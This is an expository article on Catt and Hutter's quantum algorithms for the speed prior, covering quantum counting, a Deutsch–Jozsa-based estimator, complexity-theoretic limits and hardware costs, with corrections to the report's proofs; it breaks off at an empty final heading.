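# Catt and Hutter on quantum algorithms for universal prediction

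## Universal prediction and the speed prior

Universal prediction is the problem of forecasting the next symbol of a sequence when the forecaster knows nothing about its source except that some computer program could describe it. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method, still the standard theoretical solution, weighs every program that could have produced the data so far. No computer can carry it out exactly, and the running time of the known general approximations grows exponentially with the length of the data. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked whether a quantum computer could approximate it faster.

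Elliot Catt (Australian National University) and Marcus Hutter (Australian National University and DeepMind) wrote their technical report for computer scientists and mathematicians with no physics, and much of it teaches quantum algorithms. The new material comes at the end. One quantum algorithm computes a truncated "speed prior", a computable stand-in for Solomonoff's weighting, with a quadratic speedup over the classical method. A second algorithm appears exponentially faster, but Catt and Hutter show that its advantage disappears when the probabilities are very small. They then propose AIXIq, a quantum approximation of Hutter's idealized agent AIXI, but do not prove the conjectures on which its quality depends. AIXI motivated the work, because they considered none of its existing approximations viable and hoped that a quantum speedup might change that once large enough machines exist.

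### The Solomonoff prior

Take a universal machine, which can run any program, and feed it random bits, one fair coin flip for each. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with the string x. A particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p that print x.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) counts a program p as printing x in this sum only if the machine prints x after reading all of p and no more. Otherwise the sum would count the same program again followed by every possible string of unread bits.

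The predicted probability that the bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). For example, if 0 stands for a rainy day and 1 for a sunny one, and the weather so far is 0101000, the probability of sun tomorrow is M(01010001)/M(0101000). The probabilities of sun and rain can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total error of such forecasts is limited if a computable probability distribution μ generates the sequence. The error at each step is the squared difference between M's probability for a 1 and the true probability. Over an infinite run of predictions, the expected sum of these errors is at most K(μ)·ln 2/2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected sum is below 35. A miss of one half or more adds at least a quarter to the sum, so the expected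 number of such misses is below 140. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, for a source without randomness, M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1, because an infinite sum of positive terms is finite only if the terms shrink to zero.

However, no algorithm can compute M exactly. Its value depends on which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine this. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x later. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the total still is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) calls the prior semi-computable for this reason, and cites Solomonoff's view that it can still serve as a "gold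 standard".

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses an adversarial sequence argument, which shows that no better algorithm can make universal prediction computable. Each next bit in the sequence is the one to which M gives the lower probability. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, and by Solomonoff's bound M's forecasts would converge on it. But by construction M never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. The same argument applies to any computable predictor, so a predictor that meets the bound for all computable sources must be incomputable. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one, though slowly, so quantum hardware can speed up an approximation but cannot make such a predictor computable.

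### The speed prior

One way to get a computable prior is to penalize programs for running time as well as length. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber postulated that the total probability of all data that take longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. He built his prior on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST allots 2^(i−|p|) steps to each program p of at most i bits. An extra bit of length halves a program's allotment, and each new phase doubles it. There are 2^k programs of length k, so each length takes 2^i steps in phase i, and the whole phase takes i·2^i.

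The speed prior weights phase i by 2^(−i) and adds up the programs that succeed in it:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · S_i(x), where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i.

For example, a 10-bit program that needs 64 steps to print x has a budget of 2^(i−10) steps in phase i, so it first succeeds in phase 16. In that phase it contributes 2^(−16) · 2^(−10) = 2^(−26) to the speed prior of x. Its contribution halves with each later phase, for a total of 2^(−25). In the Solomonoff prior, the same program would have weight 2^(−10) regardless of its running time.

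Filan and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. Up to a constant factor, S(x) equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t over the programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps p needs. For the 10-bit program this gives 2^(−20)/64 = 2^(−26), within a factor of two of the exact figure. Length counts twice because a longer program has a lower weight and also gets enough running time only in a later phase. Running time has a milder effect, since doubling it halves a program's contribution.

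Schmidhuber also drew conclusions about physics from this prior, one of which seems at odds with Catt and Hutter's project. If our universe were a sample from S, universes that take a lot of computation would be improbable. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, therefore predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would need exponentially growing resources. He made this prediction at least as early as his announcement of the 2002 conference paper on the speed prior. Marchal (2002) quoted that announcement in full in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: colt*. In a later statement on the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber said that machines for simulating quantum systems may work nicely, but he kept the prediction for universal quantum computers of the kind meant to break codes. His argument depends on the premise that the universe is a sample from S, which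 Catt and Hutter don't need because they use S as a forecasting tool.

How hard S is to compute depends on what counts as a good approximation. An estimate has additive error ε if it lies within ε of the true value, and relative error ε if it lies within a fraction ε of the true value. If the true value is 2^(−20), an estimate of zero has an additive error of only about one in a million, but a relative error of 100 percent. Prediction requires a small relative error because it divides one small number by another. Filan and colleagues showed that exponential time is enough to compute S to within any fixed relative error. By applying the adversarial-sequence argument to the approximation, they also showed that polynomial time is not enough. Their lower bound concerns the worst case. If some program generates a sequence in polynomial time, one can also approximate S along that sequence in polynomial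 time.

### The fixed-length version

Catt and Hutter cut the double sum down at both ends. They admit only programs exactly as long as the data, n bits, and they stop after n² phases. Every admitted program now has the same weight, 2^(−n), which moves to the front of the formula:

S(x) = 2^(−n) · Σ 2^(−i) · L_i, for i from 1 to n²,

where L_i is the number of n-bit programs that print x in phase i. Computing the prior has become a matter of counting. Catt and Hutter concede that they cannot guarantee convergence to Schmidhuber's prior, and add that any finite limit on running time would have the same drawback.

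Catt and Hutter's classical algorithm uses brute force. In phase i, it tests each of the N = 2^n programs, counts those that print x, and adds 2^(−(i+n)) times the count to a running total. They count testing one program in phase i as i steps, so testing it in every phase takes 1 + 2 + … + n² steps, roughly n^4/2. The whole computation therefore takes O(n^4 2^n) steps, meaning n^4 2^n up to a constant factor. For 20 bits of data, that is 80,200 steps for each of 1,048,576 programs, or about 84 billion in all. For 40 bits, it is about 1.4 × 10^18. Computing a conditional probability takes two such runs.

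Some of this computation is redundant, because a program that prints x in one phase also prints it in every later phase. One could instead run each program once for n² steps, record when x appears, and get the same answer in O(n² 2^n) time. This still leaves the factor 2^n, which dominates the running time.

A more serious problem is that the formula excludes the programs that make universal prediction work. Catt and Hutter keep Schmidhuber's condition that a program p prints x only if no shorter beginning of p already does. In the original, this condition prevents double counting, but Catt and Hutter combine it with a fixed program length. Suppose that length is 20 bits and an 8-bit program prints a 20-bit string. The program is too short to count, and its 20-bit extensions do not count because their first 8 bits already print the string. The formula therefore counts only programs that need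 all 20 bits to print the string, and these do not compress it.

Allowing padding fixes this problem. Every n-bit string on which the machine prints x then counts, whether or not the machine reads the last bits. The 8-bit program has 2^12 = 4,096 paddings to 20 bits. Each weighs 2^(−20), so together they restore the program's weight of 2^(−8). The algorithms still work, because the change only makes the test on each program simpler.

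The second problem is running time. Catt and Hutter chose n² phases so that each run of the universal machine would take polynomial time, and their totals treat the phase number i as a number of steps. But the phases come from FAST, which allows an n-bit program 2^(i−n) steps in phase i. In the last phase that is 2^(n²−n) steps, which for 20 bits of data is 2^380, a 115-digit number. In one proof, they give the running time of a phase as 2^i but then sum i instead of 2^i.

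The definition of phase i changes the prior. If phase i means i steps, a program with running time T first succeeds in phase T, and its contribution falls as 2^(−T). With FAST's budgets, it falls as 1/T. For 20 bits of data with padding allowed, an 8-bit program that runs for 64 steps contributes 2,048 times as much under FAST's budgets as a 20-bit program that runs for 32. If phases are steps, the 20-bit program contributes about a million times as much as the 8-bit one, because the 8-bit program's 32 extra steps reduce its contribution by a factor of 2^32, while its shorter length increases it by a factor of only 2^12. This prior favors whichever programs print the data soonest and hardly favors simple explanations, but it is the one to which the O(n^4 2^n) bound applies.

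A different cutoff would reconcile the two. If FAST kept its budgets but stopped after about n + c·log₂ n phases, for some constant c, the last budget would be n^c steps, which is polynomial, and the penalty would still be 1/T. With padding, each program's weight would then be proportional to 2^(−|p|)/T. Apart from the cutoffs and a factor common to all programs, this is a second speed prior, proposed by Filan and colleagues, who proved stronger prediction guarantees for it than for Schmidhuber's.

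A smaller defect would remain after both repairs. The limits on length and time grow with the data, so a program that is too slow to count toward S(x) may still be fast enough to count toward S(x0). The definition therefore allows S(x0) to exceed S(x), which would make the quotient S(x0)/S(x) greater than 1. Dividing S(x0) and S(x1) by their sum is safer, because both have the same limits.

### Qubits, oracles and measurement

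A classical bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit has a complex amplitude for each value, α for 0 and β for 1, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A register of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the N = 2^n strings of n bits, and a state with more than one nonzero amplitude is called a superposition. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit in a register of zeros produces a superposition of all N strings, each with amplitude 1/√N. If the strings represent programs, this state is a superposition of all n-bit programs.

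An oracle is a subroutine that marks the strings with some property. For the speed prior, it computes f(p), which is 1 if the program p prints x within the limit of the current phase and 0 otherwise. Quantum operations must be reversible, so the oracle keeps p and adds the answer to an extra qubit y, turning (p, y) into (p, y ⊕ f(p)), where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. The analysis treats the oracle as a black box and counts how often an algorithm uses it, though each use requires running a program.

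A single check of the superposition attaches the right answer to all N programs, but it does not complete the count, because the answers can only be read by measuring the register. A measurement returns one string, with a probability equal to the squared absolute value of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition. Since all the amplitudes are equal in size, the result is one program picked at random, together with its answer. Anyone can do the same on a classical computer by tossing n coins and running the program that comes up. If one program in a million prints x, the answer will almost always be 0.

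Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel. A fair coin tossed twice is as random after the second toss as after the first, but a qubit that starts at 0 always measures as 0 after two applications of the Hadamard gate. The first application gives both values the amplitude 1/√2. In the second, the value 1 receives +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the value 0 receives +1/2 twice. A useful quantum algorithm has to arrange such cancellations so that the final measurement depends on the desired quantity, here L, the number of programs that print the data. Quantum counting does this with about √N uses of the oracle, while enumeration needs N.

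## The quadratic speedup from quantum counting

Quantum counting extends Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds a marked item in an unsorted list. Here the marked items are the L programs, out of N, that print the data. The algorithm starts with the equal superposition of all N programs and repeats one step, the Grover iteration, which shifts amplitude from the unmarked programs to the marked ones.

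### Grover search as a rotation

In each iteration, the oracle flips the sign of every marked program's amplitude. This works because the extra qubit y starts with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2, so swapping them multiplies the state by −1. A second operation, which does not use the oracle, then reflects all N amplitudes about their average.

Suppose one program out of 16 prints the data. All the amplitudes start at 0.25. The oracle marks this program by changing its amplitude to −0.25, which lowers the average to about 0.219. Reflecting every amplitude about this average raises the marked one to 0.6875 and lowers the other fifteen to 0.1875. After one iteration, the chance of measuring the marked program is about 0.47, up from 1/16.

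The marked programs always share one amplitude and the unmarked programs another, so we can draw the state as an arrow in a plane with one axis for each group. The arrow starts at an angle of θ/2 from the unmarked axis, where sin(θ/2) = √(L/N). Each iteration consists of two reflections, which together rotate the arrow by θ. After k iterations its angle is (2k+1)θ/2, and a measurement returns a marked program with probability sin²((2k+1)θ/2). If L is much smaller than N, about (π/4)√(N/L) iterations bring the arrow close to the marked axis.

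With one marked program out of 16, θ/2 is about 14.5 degrees. Three iterations rotate the arrow to 101 degrees, where the probability of success is 0.96. A fourth rotates it too far and lowers the probability to 0.58. Catt and Hutter round (π/4)√(N/L) up, which gives four iterations here instead of three. Choosing the right number of iterations requires knowing L.

### From the angle to the count

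Since L = N·sin²(θ/2), measuring the angle gives the count. Brassard, Høyer and Tapp (1998), in *Quantum Counting*, do this with phase estimation, a method that Shor's factoring algorithm also uses. They add a second register, a counter, in an equal superposition of the numbers from 0 to P−1. For each counter value k, the computer applies k Grover iterations to the programs, all in superposition. The amplitude of the marked programs then oscillates with k, repeating every 2π/θ iterations. A Fourier transform of the counter concentrates the amplitude near the oscillation's frequency, and a measurement returns a whole number f close to Pθ/2π. It may instead return P − f, which gives the same count. The estimate of L is N·sin²(πf/P).

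In the example with 16 programs, the wave repeats every 12.4 iterations. If P = 64, the most likely result is f = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.94 and rounds to L = 1. This takes 64 uses of the oracle for a list of 16, so the method saves work only for long lists. Aaronson and Rall (2019), in *Quantum Approximate Counting, Simplified*, show that the Fourier transform is unnecessary. They achieve the same accuracy with Grover iterations alone, and the number of oracle uses is of the same order.

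Brassard and colleagues' estimate, with P = c√N uses of the oracle, is within 2π√L/c + π²/c² of L with a probability of at least 0.81. The error is therefore of order √L for about √N uses. A classical computer that tests m random programs has a standard error of about √(LN/m), so it needs about N runs for the same accuracy, which is enough to test every program. Suppose that 100 of the 2^20 programs of 20 bits print the data. With 8,192 uses of the oracle, quantum counting gets within about 8 of the right number with the same probability, while a random sample of 8,192 programs would contain, on average, fewer than one such program.

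The method also works for small counts, which matters because prediction requires a small relative error. If no program prints the data, the arrow never moves, so the estimate is exactly zero. If exactly one does, 16√N uses of the oracle bring the error below 0.44, so rounding gives the exact count.

### Catt and Hutter's algorithm

Catt and Hutter's Algorithm 3 keeps the loop over n² phases from their classical algorithm, but uses quantum counting within each phase instead of testing all N programs. Phase i then takes about 2^(n/2) oracle calls of i steps each, so the total is O(n^4 2^(n/2)) steps instead of O(n^4 2^n). For 20 bits of data, ignoring constant factors, that is about 82 million steps instead of 84 billion.

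For n = 40, enumeration runs about 10^12 programs in each phase, while quantum counting needs about 10^6 iterations. For n = 100, the numbers are about 10^30 and 10^15. With the same effort, quantum counting can therefore handle data about twice as long.

The pseudocode needs a correction because it counts the same programs in every phase, those that print x by the final phase. The sum would then be almost exactly 2^(−n) times that count, with no penalty for slow programs. Catt and Hutter attribute i steps to phase i, which suggests they meant to count the programs that print x in phase i.

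Catt and Hutter's proof of correctness also has an error. Quantum counting sometimes returns a bad estimate, and they set the probability of this to 1/n² in each phase. They give the chance that all n² estimates are good as (1 + 1/n²)^(n²), which is greater than 1. For independent runs, the correct expression is (1 − 1/n²)^(n²), which is about 1/e, or 0.37, so at least one estimate is more likely than not to be bad. They also undercount the iterations needed for this error rate. In their version of phase estimation, a lower error rate requires a counter with more qubits, and each additional qubit doubles the number of iterations. An error rate of 1/n² multiplies the iterations by about n²/2, a factor missing from their total.

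A remedy that takes fewer steps is to run the basic version, which succeeds with probability 0.81, several times in each phase and take the median. The median can be bad only if at least half of the runs are bad, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of runs. The number of runs per phase therefore only has to grow like log n, for a total of O(n^4 log n · 2^(n/2)) steps. For 20 bits of data, 25 runs in each of the 400 phases give a better than 90 percent chance that every count is good. The median is safer than the majority answer, which Brassard and colleagues suggest, because good estimates can differ slightly from one another.

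### Limits on black-box algorithms

Any algorithm that treats the programs as a black box needs about √N uses of the oracle. For search, Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that for any number of uses up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a higher chance of finding a single marked item than Grover's. For counting, Nayak and Wu (1999), in *The quantum query complexity of approximating the median and related statistics*, proved that an additive error of Δ requires on the order of √(N/Δ) + √(L(N−L))/Δ uses. If Δ is √L and L is a small fraction of N, this is about √N, so quantum counting is optimal up to a constant factor.

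These bounds assume that an algorithm can learn about a program only by querying the oracle, but an algorithm can also inspect the programs of a universal machine directly. Suppose the machine prints a wrong bit after reading only the first 5 bits of a 40-bit program. All 2^35 programs that begin with those 5 bits then fail, so a classical search can skip them. The bounds do not rule out a classical or quantum algorithm that exploits such structure much further, though an exponential gain is unlikely if the counting problem is #P-hard, as Catt and Hutter suspect.

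But quantum computers can sometimes exploit structure too. Brassard and colleagues considered heuristics that make random but well-informed guesses. If such a heuristic finds a marked item in expected time T, a quantum search over its guesses takes time on the order of √T.

### Better classical methods

FAST is sometimes a better classical method than enumeration. Filan and colleagues derived their exponential bound for Schmidhuber's original speed prior by running FAST and stopping early. The phases after phase k add at most 2^(−k) in total to the prior, so one can stop when this is a small enough fraction of the sum so far. In the worst case, their bound allows about 2n phases and 2^(2n) steps, up to polynomial factors, which is more than enumerating the n-bit programs takes. But if a short, fast program prints the data, the sum is large and FAST can stop much sooner.

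In the earlier example, a 10-bit program prints the data in 64 steps. If the data is 60 bits long, 29 phases of the better classical method are enough for a relative error below 10 percent, because this program alone contributes 2^(−25) to the prior. Those phases take about 30 billion steps, while the quantum method, Algorithm 3, would take about 7 × 10^15, more than 200,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two methods compute different priors.

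Prediction also requires the prior for the less likely next bit. To bound this prior, Filan and colleagues considered a program that runs the short program for n bits and then prints the other bit. Specifying n takes about 2·log₂ n extra bits, which lowers the prior by a factor of about n^4. The computation therefore still takes polynomial time if the sequence can be computed in polynomial time.

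If the fixed-length prior allows padding, quantum counting can benefit from short programs too. A program p of |p| bits has 2^(n−|p|) paddings, so once p has had time to finish, N/L is at most 2^|p|. For a fixed relative error, quantum counting needs on the order of √(N/L) oracle calls, apart from a very slowly growing factor, while random sampling needs on the order of N/L runs. For a 10-bit program, these numbers are at most 32 and 1,024, so the difference hardly matters. For a 60-bit program, they are about 10^9 and 10^18. The speedup is therefore most useful for long data whose shortest program is also fairly long.

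### The cost on real hardware

These counts assume that using the quantum oracle once takes no more computation than running a program classically. But the oracle must simulate a universal machine in superposition and then undo the simulation to clear its working memory. Any leftover results would stay correlated with the programs and prevent the amplitudes from canceling. The simulation must also run for the full time limit, whereas a classical computer can stop running a program at the first wrong bit.

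Cryptographers have estimated the computation needed for a similar search, for the key of the cipher AES-128. According to the figures in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026), a classical test of one key takes about 33,000 gates, while a Grover iteration with one older circuit takes about 15 million.

The quantum gates must also be almost free of errors. Earlier work proved that a constant error rate per use of the oracle destroys Grover's advantage. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows how to recover most of it, but only if the errors are local and rarer than about 5 in 10,000. Long computations will therefore depend on error correction, which uses many physical qubits for each reliable one and slows every operation. In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a December 2025 keynote on the blog Quantum Frontiers, the physicist John Preskill said that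 current machines can perform thousands of two-qubit gates, while a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions. A cycle of error correction takes on the order of a microsecond on some solid-state hardware and a millisecond on neutral-atom machines.

Even generous assumptions leave little room for an advantage. For 40 bits of data, Algorithm 3 takes about 1.3 × 10^12 steps, ignoring constant factors. If a quantum computer could carry out each step of the universal machine in one microsecond, it would finish in about 16 days. A classical processor that performs a billion steps per second would need 45 years to enumerate the programs, but a million such processors would need only 23 minutes. A million quantum computers would take about as long, because dividing the programs among them would reduce the number of iterations each one needs by a factor of only a thousand. Zalka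 proved that no arrangement of S quantum computers can make search more than √S times faster than it is on one. For 100 bits, a single quantum computer at the same speed would need almost 2 billion years.

Recent estimates for other problems are similarly discouraging. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) compares random walks on specialized classical chips with a quantum version that has a quadratic speedup. Even on optimistic assumptions about hardware, the quantum version overtakes the classical one only for computations that last about 1,000 years. A new method with a larger speedup reduces this to less than a day. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) concludes that classical hardware still beats quantum hardware on both speed and cost at inverting the hash function SHA-256, a brute-force search much like the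 search for programs. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) leave quadratic speedups out of *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* because they assume that a practical advantage will probably require more.

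## Why the speed prior resists an exponential speedup

Catt and Hutter's second quantum algorithm replaces quantum counting with an adaptation of the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, the earliest example of an exponential quantum speedup. The new algorithm's stated running time is O(n^4·k/ε²), where ε is the permitted additive error and k controls the risk of a larger one. No factor in this formula grows exponentially with n unless ε has to shrink as n grows.

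### The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm

Suppose a function f assigns 0 or 1 to each of the N = 2^n strings of n bits. Either every string gets a 0 or half get a 1, and the task is to find out which. A classical computer that must never err may have to evaluate f on N/2 + 1 strings, because the first N/2 could all give 0 in either case. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm needs only one quantum query to f.

Like Grover's search, the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N strings, and the oracle flips the sign of each marked string's amplitude. A second round of Hadamard gates then mixes the amplitudes. The all-zero string receives +1/N from each unmarked string and −1/N from each marked one, so with L marked strings its amplitude is 1 − 2L/N. If f is 0 everywhere, this amplitude is 1 and a measurement always returns the all-zero string. If half the strings are marked, the contributions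 cancel, so a measurement never returns the all-zero string.

The gap is exponential only if the answer must be certain. A classical computer that tests 20 random strings and finds only zeros can conclude that f is 0 everywhere, with a risk of error below one in a million.

Catt and Hutter apply the same circuit to an arbitrary f. The all-zero string then appears with probability q = (1 − 2L/N)². Repeated runs give an estimate of q, and L/N = (1 − √q)/2. (The formula can't distinguish L from N − L, which is harmless if fewer than half of the programs print the data.)

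Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. After m runs, the probability that the observed frequency differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With m = k/ε² runs, this bound is 2e^(−2k). For ε = 0.01 and k = 3, m is 30,000 and the bound is about 0.5 percent. The inequality bounds the error in q, but the error in L/N is no larger if at most a quarter of the programs print the data.

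Algorithm 4 repeats this estimate in each of the n² phases. Phase i takes k/ε² runs of i steps each, which gives the total of O(n^4·k/ε²). The risks add up over the phases to at most 2n²e^(−2k), so k has to grow with n, but only slowly. For 40 bits of data, k = 6 keeps the total risk below 2 percent. With ε = 0.01, the computation takes about 77 billion steps, while enumeration takes 1.4 × 10^18.

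Lemma 6.2 in Catt and Hutter's report makes the algorithm look better than it is, because it states the error bound for L, the number of programs, when the bound holds only for the fraction L/N. For 20-bit programs, an error of 0.01 in the fraction is an error of more than 10,000 in the number. Read literally, the lemma would make exact counting possible in about a dozen runs for data of any length, which contradicts Nayak and Wu's lower bound. The pseudocode makes the same mistake by multiplying each estimate by 2^(−(i+n)), the right weight for a number of programs, when a fraction needs the weight 2^(−i). With the correct weight, the errors of all the phases add up to less than ε, so the theorem about the algorithm still holds.

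### Where the exponential gain comes from

A classical computer can get the same guarantee by running random programs. The fraction that print the data estimates L/N, and by Hoeffding's inequality, k/ε² runs are again enough. This number does not depend on n, so for ε = 0.01 and k = 3 it is 30,000 whether n is 20 or 2,000. The exponential speedup over enumeration therefore comes from accepting an additive error and does not require a quantum computer.

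The Deutsch–Jozsa circuit gives only a constant-factor speedup. If few programs print the data, a run of the circuit returns something other than zeros with probability about 4L/N, while a randomly chosen program prints the data with probability L/N. The quantum version therefore needs about a quarter as many runs, but some of this saving is lost because the quantum oracle has to undo each simulation.

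Amplitude estimation, which is quantum counting applied to the fraction L/N, does give a quantum speedup. After P uses of the oracle, the error in the angle θ is of order 1/P, and so is the error in the fraction. The number of uses needed to reach error ε therefore grows like 1/ε instead of the classical 1/ε².

For ε = 0.01, taking the median of 15 quantum estimates with 512 oracle calls each requires 7,680 calls, compared with 30,000 for classical sampling at a similar risk. For ε = 0.0001, the quantum method needs about one million calls and classical sampling about 300 million. The advantage grows with the precision but is still only quadratic.

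### Why small probabilities remove the advantage

An additive error of 0.01 is far too large for this problem. There are N programs of n bits and N strings of n bits, and each program prints at most one of these strings as its first n bits. So on average at most one program prints a given string, and a typical value of L/N is at most about 2^(−n), which is about one in a trillion for n = 40.

The prior is also tiny, even for very regular data. A machine prints at most one bit per step, so no program can print n bits before phase n, and the weights of the remaining phases add up to less than 2^(−(n−1)). For 8 bits or more, the prior is therefore below 0.01, and answering "zero" meets the theorem's guarantee for ε = 0.01 without any computation. The phase weights are known and can be factored out of a prediction, but the fraction L/N can't.

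Catt and Hutter raise this objection themselves, using a random string y as an example. Predicting whether 1 comes next requires the priors of y and y1, and ε must be at most about 2^(−n). The running time then rises to O(k·n^4·2^(2n)), which is worse than enumeration's O(n^4·2^n). For 20 bits and k = 3, each phase would take about 3.3 trillion runs, while enumeration tests about one million programs.

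This somewhat overstates the number of runs needed, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the lower variance in the frequency of a rare event. Estimating L/N to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100 runs that return something other than zeros, or 25·N/L runs in total. If only one program prints the data, that is still 25 times as many runs as enumeration needs for the exact answer.

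Suppose that out of 2^40 programs, three print x0 and one prints x1. Ignoring running times, the predicted probability of a 0 should be 75 percent. With 30,000 runs for each string, the chance that even one run returns something other than zeros is less than one in two million. Both estimates will almost certainly be zero, which makes the prediction zero divided by zero. Any other pair of numbers between 0 and 0.01 would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any prediction.

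### The argument from counting problems

Catt and Hutter also argue that no other quantum algorithm is likely to do much better. Their argument uses #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an efficiently checkable problem. They reason that the fixed-length speed prior is in #P and is probably as hard as anything in #P, so a fast quantum algorithm for it would have drastic consequences.

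The first part holds if phase i means i steps, because a computer can then check in polynomial time whether a program prints the data in a given phase. Multiplying the prior, which is a fraction, by 2^(n²+n) gives the whole number Σ 2^(n²−i)·L_i. This number counts checkable objects, each made up of a phase i, a program that succeeds in that phase and an arbitrary string of n² − i bits. With FAST's budgets, a check in the last phases could take exponential time, so the proof would fail.

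The second part is Catt and Hutter's unproven conjecture that computing the speed prior is #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. The conjecture is plausible because a universal machine can run any checking procedure. One could try to encode a logical formula in the string x and consider programs that contain a candidate solution and print x only if the solution is correct. But the prior counts every program that prints x, including those that copy it out. These could outweigh the ones that check solutions, so a proof would have to separate the two groups.

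The third part needs two corrections. Catt and Hutter place BQP inside NP. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with small error, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a classical computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that NP contains BQP, and *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) lists whether it does among the field's defining open questions.

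There is even some evidence against BQP ⊆ NP. Raz and Tal (2019), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, constructed an oracle with which quantum computers can solve a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy (PH). PH starts with P and NP, and each higher level allows one more alternation of "there is" and "for all". The problem is to tell whether the second half of a long, random-looking list of signs is correlated with a Fourier transform of the first half. A quantum computer can detect the correlation with few queries, while algorithms in PH do hardly better than guessing. An oracle result doesn't settle what happens without the oracle, but it means that a proof of BQP ⊆ NP could not treat computations as black boxes.

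The argument works without this inclusion. Earlier work proved that BQP lies in P^#P, the class of problems a classical computer can solve in polynomial time with a subroutine for #P. If the speed prior is #P-hard and a quantum computer can compute it in polynomial time, then BQP and P^#P are equal.

The second correction is to Catt and Hutter's conclusion that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, meaning that its higher levels would add nothing to the lower ones. Known results imply only that BQP would contain the hierarchy, because Toda's theorem places all of it inside P^#P. Aaronson and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which BQP equals P^#P and the hierarchy still has infinitely many distinct levels. A proof of collapse would therefore need methods that do not carry over to oracles.

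For classical algorithms, the collapse of the hierarchy does follow. One can treat a randomized algorithm as an ordinary algorithm that takes a list of coin flips as an extra input, and then count the lists that make it answer yes. A quantum algorithm has no such list, because its randomness arises only at the final measurement, after the amplitudes have canceled. Catt and Hutter cite a result about the opposite case, which is that the hierarchy would collapse if a classical computer could efficiently simulate a boson sampler, a kind of optical quantum computer.

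The corrected consequence, that quantum computers could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, is still drastic. Aaronson and colleagues report that many experts guess quantum computers can't do this.

However, the conjecture is about computing the prior exactly, while prediction needs only an approximation with small relative error. Approximate counting is probably much easier. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can do approximate counting in polynomial time, which places the problem within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. If approximating the speed prior were #P-hard, the hierarchy would collapse. A proof of Catt and Hutter's conjecture would therefore leave open whether a quantum computer can approximate the prior well enough for prediction.

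Approximate counting in general is still at least as hard as NP, since an estimate with a small relative error is enough to tell whether any solution exists. For the speed prior, the corresponding question is whether any n-bit program prints the data within the time limit. Catt and Hutter do not show that this question is NP-hard.

### The adversarial sequence

Filan and colleagues' lower bound applies to approximations and does not depend on any conjecture. The proof uses an adversarial sequence, like the proof that M is incomputable.

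If a classical algorithm could approximate Schmidhuber's speed prior to within a fixed relative error in polynomial time, a classical computer could also generate the adversarial sequence in polynomial time. The speed prior should then learn to predict that sequence. If a program of |p| bits prints the first n bits in t steps, the prior's total shortfall (the sum of 1 minus the probability of each actual bit) is at most about 2|p|·ln 2 + ln t. When t is polynomial in n, this bound grows only like log n.

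But each actual bit is the one the algorithm rates less likely. If the estimates are within 10 percent, the true prior gives each actual bit a probability of at most 0.55, so the shortfall grows by at least 0.45 per bit. If the program is 1,000 bits long and takes n^5 steps, the shortfall after 10,000 bits should be at most about 1,430, apart from a constant. But it is at least 4,500, so the algorithm cannot exist.

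The contradiction disappears if the algorithm is quantum. A quantum computer could generate the sequence in polynomial time, but the speed prior weighs programs by their running time on a classical machine. Simulating the quantum computer classically may take exponentially many steps, in which case ln t grows at least in proportion to n. The permitted shortfall can then be as large as the actual one, so the prior need not predict the sequence at all.

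The proof implies that if a fast quantum algorithm gave the same answers on every run, with errors of at most 10 percent, every classical program for the adversarial sequence would need at least about 2^(0.65n) steps. The algorithm would thus show that quantum computers have an exponential advantage over classical ones. Aaronson and colleagues list as an open problem whether quantum computers can efficiently solve anything that classical ones can't. Proving that such an algorithm works would be at least as hard as settling that question.

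### Prediction and one-way puzzles

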